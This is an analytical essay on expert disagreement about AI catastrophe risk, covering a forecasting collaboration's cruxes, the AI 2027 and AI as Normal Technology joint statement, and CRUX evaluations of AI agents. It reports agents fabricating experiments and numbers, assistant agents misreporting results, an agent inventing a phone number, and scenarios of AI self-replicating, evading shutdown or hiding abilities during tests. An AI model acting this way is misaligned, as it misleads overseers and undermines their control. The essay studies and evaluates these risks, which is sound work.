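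Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. As in the psychologists' protocol, the two summarized each other's views, and then they tried to think of cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four further questions, some of which were reworded from the first 33.

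### Who moved, and why

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. But the skeptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, because some of the most worried skeptics became less worried.

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Of the five who gave a reason, three cited the political and public response to AI risk, which had been stronger than they expected in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The fourth had found evidence that our species was less to blame for the extinction of other human species than they had thought. The fifth said the project's discussions had led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

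Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so it can't show how much of the five-point drop in the concerned experts' median forecast came from talking to skeptics. The participants' explanations suggest that these conversations caused little of the drop.

Some members of the two groups were also closer than the medians suggest. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic was at 2%. Their forecasts were much closer to each other than those of most pairs within the concerned group, where forecasts ran up to 55%.

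### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters never understood the case for worrying about AI. To check this, the organizers asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants closely reproduced the skeptics' points that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics described how fast AI was improving, how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, and what incentives companies have to be careless.

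However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right, was missing from the skeptics' version. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi had made the same point during the project, calling one way of reasoning "default-success" and the other "default-failure".

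The choice of default greatly affects the risk estimate. Suppose five independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, so the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If extinction requires all five, the risk is about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the risk is about 97%. From the concerned side's point of view, a skeptic could learn every argument for concern and still combine them using the wrong default.

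Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though some on both sides complained of being misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right to me because the organizers themselves judged how well the two sets of arguments matched. Still, ignorance of the other side's case is no longer a good explanation for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

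### Value of information

To compare possible cruxes, the organizers measured how much the answer to each question would matter to a participant, which they called the value of information. For each question, participants forecast the probability that the answer would be yes, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it was, P(U|C). The organizers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the participant's present forecast.

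In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happened, she would raise her forecast to 28%. That scenario contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 percentage points, to her 20%. The remaining 10.2 points must come from the other 65% of cases, so her forecast if it doesn't happen must be 15.7%.

The value of information is the average distance between her present forecast and her later one:

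VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

The distance D is relative entropy, which measures how much accuracy someone would lose by sticking with the old forecast, *q*, if the new one, *p*, is right:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With base-10 logarithms, the distance from 20% to 28% is 0.00797 and the distance from 20% to 15.7% is 0.00267. Alice's value of information is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

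That number means little unless it is compared with the most she could learn. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would move her forecast to 100% with probability 0.2 and to 0% with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.217. The shutdown question is worth only 2.08% of that, even though its answer would either raise her forecast to 28% or lower it to 15.7%. A low percentage of the maximum therefore doesn't mean that a question is useless.

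The best questions for the concerned group scored about as well as Alice's. When the organizers instead took each person's own best question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

### Why a skeptic cannot expect to move far

A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. This limits how far a skeptic can expect their forecast to move.

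Suppose a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% thinks there is a probability *q* that events by 2030 will raise it to 1%. Those cases alone contribute *q* × 1% to the present forecast. Since the total is 0.1%, *q* can't be more than 10%, and it can be that high only if the forecast would fall to zero in every other case.

One skeptic discovered this halfway through the project. The skeptic had started with a forecast of one in 100 million, then guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. But a forecast with a 50% chance of rising can at most double. "Maybe that means my forecast is too low", the skeptic concluded, and multiplied it by ten. The skeptic later raised it to one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

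The limit makes skeptics look more closed-minded than they are. Measured in relative entropy, the most that someone who forecasts 25% can learn about the ultimate question is about 70 times the most that someone who forecasts 0.1% can learn. The organizers therefore also reported each value as a share of the maximum.

The measure also gives little weight to shocks that people think unlikely. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion in damage. The median skeptic saw only a 0.25% chance of this, but would raise their forecast to 1.3% if it happened, more than ten times the starting figure. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". They also recalculated the skeptics' values using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, which made one question, about tests for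 dangerous AI abilities, about 120 times as valuable. If the concerned group is right about how likely that result is, the skeptics should expect to learn much more from it than they currently expect to.

### Value of discrimination

An answer that matters to two people may still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much closer an answer should bring them. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the organizers measured disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which is zero when the forecasts are equal. The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the disagreement they expect after the answer:

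VOD = disagreement now − [g × disagreement if yes + (1 − g) × disagreement if no]

Here *g* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, the question is a convergent crux and answering it should narrow the gap, while a negative result makes it a divergent crux, which should widen the gap.

In an ideal case, the two people agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Alice thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 99% likely and doom 60% likely, while Bob puts both at 1%. If AGI arrived, Bob would also put doom at 60%. Their disagreement, now 1.28 on this scale, would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI arriving is 50%, so they should expect finding out whether it arrives to remove about 40%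 of their disagreement.

Nothing the participants found came close to that. The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question should narrow their disagreement most. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

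The median pair on this question were Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of 22%. On the logarithmic scale, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report an expected gap of 21.5 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7. By either method, learning the answer to this question, one of the best that 22 people found in eight weeks, should bring the pair about one point closer.

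Even that point depends on whose probabilities one uses. A "yes" would push the two further apart, so any narrowing has to come from a "no". With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own forecast to drift in either direction. The calculated gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming finding is less likely, which makes the compromise probability lower than Yael's. The expected convergence is therefore a prediction that Yael will probably turn out to have worried too much about this particular ability.

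People also disagreed about what it would mean if METR announced the finding. Kim, a skeptic and one of the least worried people in the project, would go from 0.02% to 5%, calling a self-copying AI "an incredibly scary thing". Ume, a concerned participant and one of the most worried, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned system capable of all this would be unlikely to reveal it in a test, so a successful demonstration would probably come from a safe system.

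### What each side is waiting for

The table shows each group's median answers to six of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's answers. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of a yes | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
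|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers officially declare war on each other for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
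| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most valuable question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would entirely ignore a change of mind among these researchers. Gus, a skeptic, explained that they "seem to think very differently to me".

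The participants probably meant that if people whose judgment they trust changed their minds, they would assume something important had happened, not that they would follow the crowd. This is a rather unhelpful crux, because it identifies who would have to be persuaded but not what would persuade them.

It was also the strongest divergent crux. Riley, from the concerned group, would lower a risk estimate of 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, and raise it to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so they should expect the gap between their estimates to grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

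The two groups had no top-five question in common, apart from trusting their own peers. The concerned group's other leading questions were about war, evaluations of AI abilities, and a theoretical solution to alignment. The skeptics' were about lethal technology, AI interference in an election, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and an international safety body that includes the United States and China. Settling one group's doubts would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

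Six questions scored zero for the median member of both groups, including those on near-term economic growth, a legal requirement to test AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Some of these may be talking points rather than cruxes, but the wording may also explain the scores. Several participants noted that growth had reached 4% in the 1990s without AI, so they wouldn't learn much from seeing it again. Two questions about whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals also scored zero, yet the METR question, which covers much the same behavior, scored near the top. A reasonable reading is that participants wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated and didn't much care how many papers described it.

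Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement doesn't come from different expectations about 2030. This conclusion holds for each question taken alone, but they didn't ask what people would think after several surprises together, such as a METR finding followed by a deadly accident. A series of surprises might change a skeptic's mind much more than any one of them would.

### A thousand years of AI

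At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI or its misuse, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale in the median country. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.)

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
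|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group's forecasts imply a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics' imply 30%. These figures are remarkably close for groups whose forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of more than a hundred. But the agreement is weak, because nobody alive today will see the forecasts scored, and the concerned group is mostly thinking of this century while the skeptics are mostly thinking of later ones. At least three-quarters of the concerned group also put the probability of "not in the next 1,000 years" below the skeptics' 70%.

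The same survey shows a more useful agreement about harms short of extinction this century. The medians for these harms by 2100 add up to about 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the skeptics. Sums of medians are rough, and the concerned group gave more probability to mass death while the skeptics gave more to misery. Still, the groups disagreed mainly about extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause it by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.02%.

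The concerned experts gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the skeptics gave 1%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive a catastrophe.

The two groups also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three skeptics said this would never happen. Yet most skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century. They attributed the long delay between that and displacement to tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption by businesses and governments. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build such an AI by 2100 and not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in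 the concerned group. The concerned group thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that it could act through people and computer networks without needing robots.

One long-range question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, seemed at first to capture this disagreement. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. For the concerned group, it was the most valuable question in the project, at 8.9% of the maximum.

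But the participants disagreed about whether such growth would be bad news. Ten would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, would respond very differently. Vincent's forecast would be 60%, because an AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella's would be 1%. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took such growth as proof that people had learned to control very capable systems. Settling the economists' debate about whether AI will cause explosive growth may therefore matter a great deal to both of them without bringing their views any closer together.

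### Different habits of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group often started from what happened to other animals after humans arrived, and thought the past was a poor guide to something so new. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself.

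This explanation may be right, but it has the weakest evidence of the four. The study covered only AI, so it can't show that the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if the group trusts such arguments only about AI, this could be special pleading. Another suggested that the group relies on them because of the position it is defending, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. A third accepted this but thought it no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

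The third reader's point has some force, but it is weaker because the skeptics' track records include nothing like this question. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to ask the same 22 people about a different dispute, such as the long-run effects of gene editing, and see whether they divide in the same way.

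### A question about famous mathematics problems

One of the ten-minute questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. An AI system would count as responsible if experts at Open Philanthropy judged that someone had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

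The skeptics thought this more likely than the concerned participants did, with median forecasts of 20% and 10%. Neither group expected its view of AI risk to change much, even if AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The concerned group's median would be 20% after a "yes" and 23.75% after a "no", while the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

They may have been wrong about that. They were imagining a solution at some time before 2030, but they could learn more about the speed of progress from one that came well before the deadline, alongside other advances. They also had only ten minutes to think about it.

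### How far to trust the numbers

Participants answered the question about two escalating AI disasters twice, which gives the best evidence on how much it matters to spend only ten minutes on a question. In the quick round, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast to 37% if the disasters happened. After about an hour's thought on a slightly clarified version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast, so the disasters had become a reason for less concern. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have thought mainly of the deaths and others of the crackdown that would follow.

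The forecasts for a "no" add more uncertainty, because the organizers calculated them instead of asking for them. When someone thinks a "yes" is very likely, a small change in their forecast for a "yes" has a large effect on the calculated forecast for a "no". For example, if someone whose overall forecast is 20% gives an event an 80% chance, answering 21% for a "yes" produces 16% for a "no", while answering 24% produces 4%. The organizers discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because the calculated figure was impossible or absurd, but this check can't catch careless answers that produce plausible figures.

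With 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could also be due to chance. When the organizers resampled the participants at random, the growth question stayed at the top for the concerned group almost every time. Most of the skeptics' ranking below the first few questions was noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the forecasts and the code, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

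The way the organizers chose participants probably affected how much anyone changed their views. It selected skeptics who were hard to persuade, because any tournament participant whom the arguments had persuaded in 2022 would no longer have been below 1%. Undecided people might have changed their views more.

Open Philanthropy's role is also awkward. Its staff funded the project, recommended members of the concerned group, chose reading for the skeptics and answered their questions, and its researchers were to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The concerned group may therefore represent one network of worried people better than it represents worried AI researchers in general. But any bias from this involvement should have pushed the skeptics toward concern, and their views barely changed.

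The most serious doubt is whether people can predict their own changes of mind. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. But when governments began to take notice of AI risk in the spring of 2023, three participants lowered their forecasts as a result, one from 60% to 30%. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts in 2030, when most of the questions will have answers, would show whether the cruxes they named were what changed their forecasts.

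## The authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: a joint statement and shared tests

Participants in the 2023 project used aliases and answered questions that the organizers chose. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology are widely read and give opposing accounts of AI's future. In 2025, their authors published a list of 11 points they agreed on, under their own names. The AI as Normal Technology side has since begun testing whether AI can do AI research, the ability that matters most to AI 2027's forecast.

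### The two works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 3, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It illustrated this with a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, automates AI research and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought it could easily take longer. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031.

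Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They expanded on the argument that September in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Companies have to build models and turn them into products, people have to learn to use the products, and then organizations and laws have to adapt. Better models do little to speed up the last steps. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. They note that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject this one.

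### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

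The authors use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Agreed point | Kind of statement | Do both sides mean the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology. | Forecast | Mostly. The *AI 2027* authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. |
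| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed soon would not be normal. | Conditional claim | Not entirely. They disagree about what makes something strong AGI. |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks. | Forecast | Yes about the scores, no about what the scores would show. |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived. | Forecast | Yes, but one side agreed "only barely". |
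| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. | Forecast | Only as a minimum. |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved and deserves research. | Present fact and policy | Yes, but they disagree about how much depends on solving it. |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems. | Policy | Yes for current AI. The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later. |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial. | Policy | Yes. |
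| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI. | Policy | Yes. |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. | Value | Yes, though neither side wants to force AI into everything. |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one. | Conditional claim and policy | Yes about the secrecy, no about whether rapid self-improvement would produce an explosion. |

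The second point is the least secure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is strong AGI depends partly on its environment, and that nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. Suppose a company unveils a system in 2028 that beats experts on every test, but no bank or hospital has used it yet. *AI 2027* might count it as strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor might say that nobody could know yet. Everyone could still endorse the sentence about strong AGI, because it doesn't specify which systems count.

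Some of the forecasts are also very cautious. The authors thought it "possible" that AI would beat the best humans on a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, a claim that no outcome could contradict. The fourth point is firmer. All five expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was by then 2030, so publishing this prediction was a real concession.

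The eighth point comes closest to passing all three tests of real agreement. The authors want independent audits during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want the law to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, which is inconsistent with opposing every AI law.

### Agreement without a middle ground

Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their guide why a middle position is hard to find. They see the two works as coherent worldviews that differ on how technology affects society, so combining parts of each risks contradiction. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong "wholesale".

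They also described how conversations between the two sides go wrong. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. Asked next about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give scenarios because they think the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do. The *AI 2027* team considered this a defect in the *AI as Normal Technology* framework.

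Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* authors, replied that evolution had not optimized human brains for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had answered a claim they never made, because they count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability.

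The guide and the joint article are compatible, because most of the agreed forecasts cover the years before the two accounts diverge. *AI 2027* predicts dramatic acceleration only once AI fully automates AI research. Until then, both sides can predict the same events for different reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that expectations about 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

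### How the forecasts have fared

The benchmark forecast is on course. In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) listed several popular benchmarks that their creators had replaced with harder versions within two years. AI was already approaching the limits of the harder versions.

AI also still fails at mundane tasks. ShellBench, a test from the foundation behind the agent software OpenClaw, covers 100 everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and the like. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that agents running on the leading models failed to complete four in ten tasks. The authors had predicted only that such failures might continue, and there are still two years for improvement before 2029.

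Two other forecasts are more doubtful. In explaining their first point, the authors wrote that before strong AGI, AI would speed up research "but not dramatically so". In November 2026, METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is right, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether doubling counts as dramatic, which the authors didn't define.

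The prediction that AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 is just as hard to score. Hall and Myers (2026) write in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that by November 2026, AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". But a mathematician usually picks the problem, and some people wouldn't call mathematics a science. In other fields the record is much weaker. In a test described in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on directions that scientists at US national laboratories had proposed but not published. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

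Some of the people who signed the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 no longer support it.

### How each side has changed its view

The *AI 2027* authors have moved in both directions. The milestones in this table differ, so the dates are not a single series.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI: median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI: median 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Lifland) |
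| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over the world's best human AI researchers: 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same AI researcher: likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But AI systems were improving at programming faster than they had expected, and by April this had already shortened their timelines (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

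METR's estimate then had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anyone at the upper end of that range can no longer believe that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.

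This is a large change to base mainly on one uncertain report, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But the change does show that the speed of AI-assisted research is a crux for these forecasters, because new evidence about it quickly changed their forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their priorities more than their conclusions. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so produces better AI. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and made measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement their first research question. They say they now take it seriously "precisely because our model of progress differs" from the one behind most such forecasts, and they still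 expect gradual change.

The two sides can look at the same evidence and draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI does, and Lifland and colleagues extended what appears to be the same trend to predict a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that the chart did not imply an intelligence explosion was close. He observed that AI already wrote nearly all the code at many software companies, but these companies still needed engineers and shipped products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, because people will still do the work between tasks, where it can't be specified well enough to hand over to AI.

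Their policy demands have also diverged. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Kapoor and colleagues emphasize making society more resilient. But Narayanan thinks that fully automated self-improvement could cause people to lose control of AI, and that it is a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. Both sides might therefore support rules on AI that builds its successors without human involvement. Agreement on such rules would be more specific than anything in the joint article.

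### CRUX and the App Store test

At the end of the joint article, the authors promised to keep working together on measurements to distinguish the two futures. Kapoor and Narayanan have pursued a related aim through CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. In an essay with the same title as their May 2026 paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced CRUX as a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and nonprofits, with differing expectations about AI. Members include Helen Toner of CSET and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. No *AI 2027* author is listed on the group's first paper or its later study of AI research.

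CRUX runs what its members call open-world evaluations. An agent attempts one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually on real websites and services. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, if they record the help. The researchers then judge the agent mostly by reading its logs. An evaluation can lack any one of these features and still count as open-world.

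Kapoor and colleagues designed these tests to correct two errors in benchmarks. Scores can overstate ability because a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for companies to train on. They can also understate it, such as when a login page blocks an agent that could otherwise do the job. Because the tests use only one or two runs, they can show that something is possible but not how reliably an agent does it or which model is best.

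In the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had replied.

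The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. When both sides agreed on their fourth point, they expected errors like these to persist. But the test succeeded overall, and four weeks before publishing, the researchers warned Apple that agents might soon flood the store with apps.

### Shadow evaluations of AI research

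The group had planned a new test every one or two months, including some on AI research. For the research test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues devised the "shadow evaluation" (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They gave an agent the main question from a good unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, graded the result.

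They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper's research question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and internet access.

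The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. A 4 would have been a borderline acceptance. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

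AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Unlike many of the agents in Welleck's study, these two did not misrepresent their results. Assistant agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

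The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. One added, in a side comment not meant for the review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Several graders were also co-authors of the study, and its core team was already known for doubting that self-improvement would soon produce superintelligence. The team also didn't give human researchers the same six days, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the short deadline.

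Two papers are also a very small sample. Suppose an observer thinks the agents' acceptance rate is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. If the two results are independent, two rejections raise the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to only 69%.

The researchers repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in similar ways. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. Other groups have found a similar gap between executing research and directing it:

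- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.
- Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
- OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

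Even the study's researchers are uncertain how long the gap will last. Kapoor thought fully automating open-ended research was still a long way off, according to a Nature Portfolio report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). The next month, Narayanan wrote that AI might "in the near future" overcome the limitations they had found.

### Would a different result have changed anyone's mind?

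*AI 2027* forecasts an intelligence explosion that requires AI to choose research directions as well as run experiments. Its model has a variable for this ability, called research taste, which shadow evaluations test. A long series of failures in these evaluations should move the forecast later, and a series of acceptances should move it earlier.

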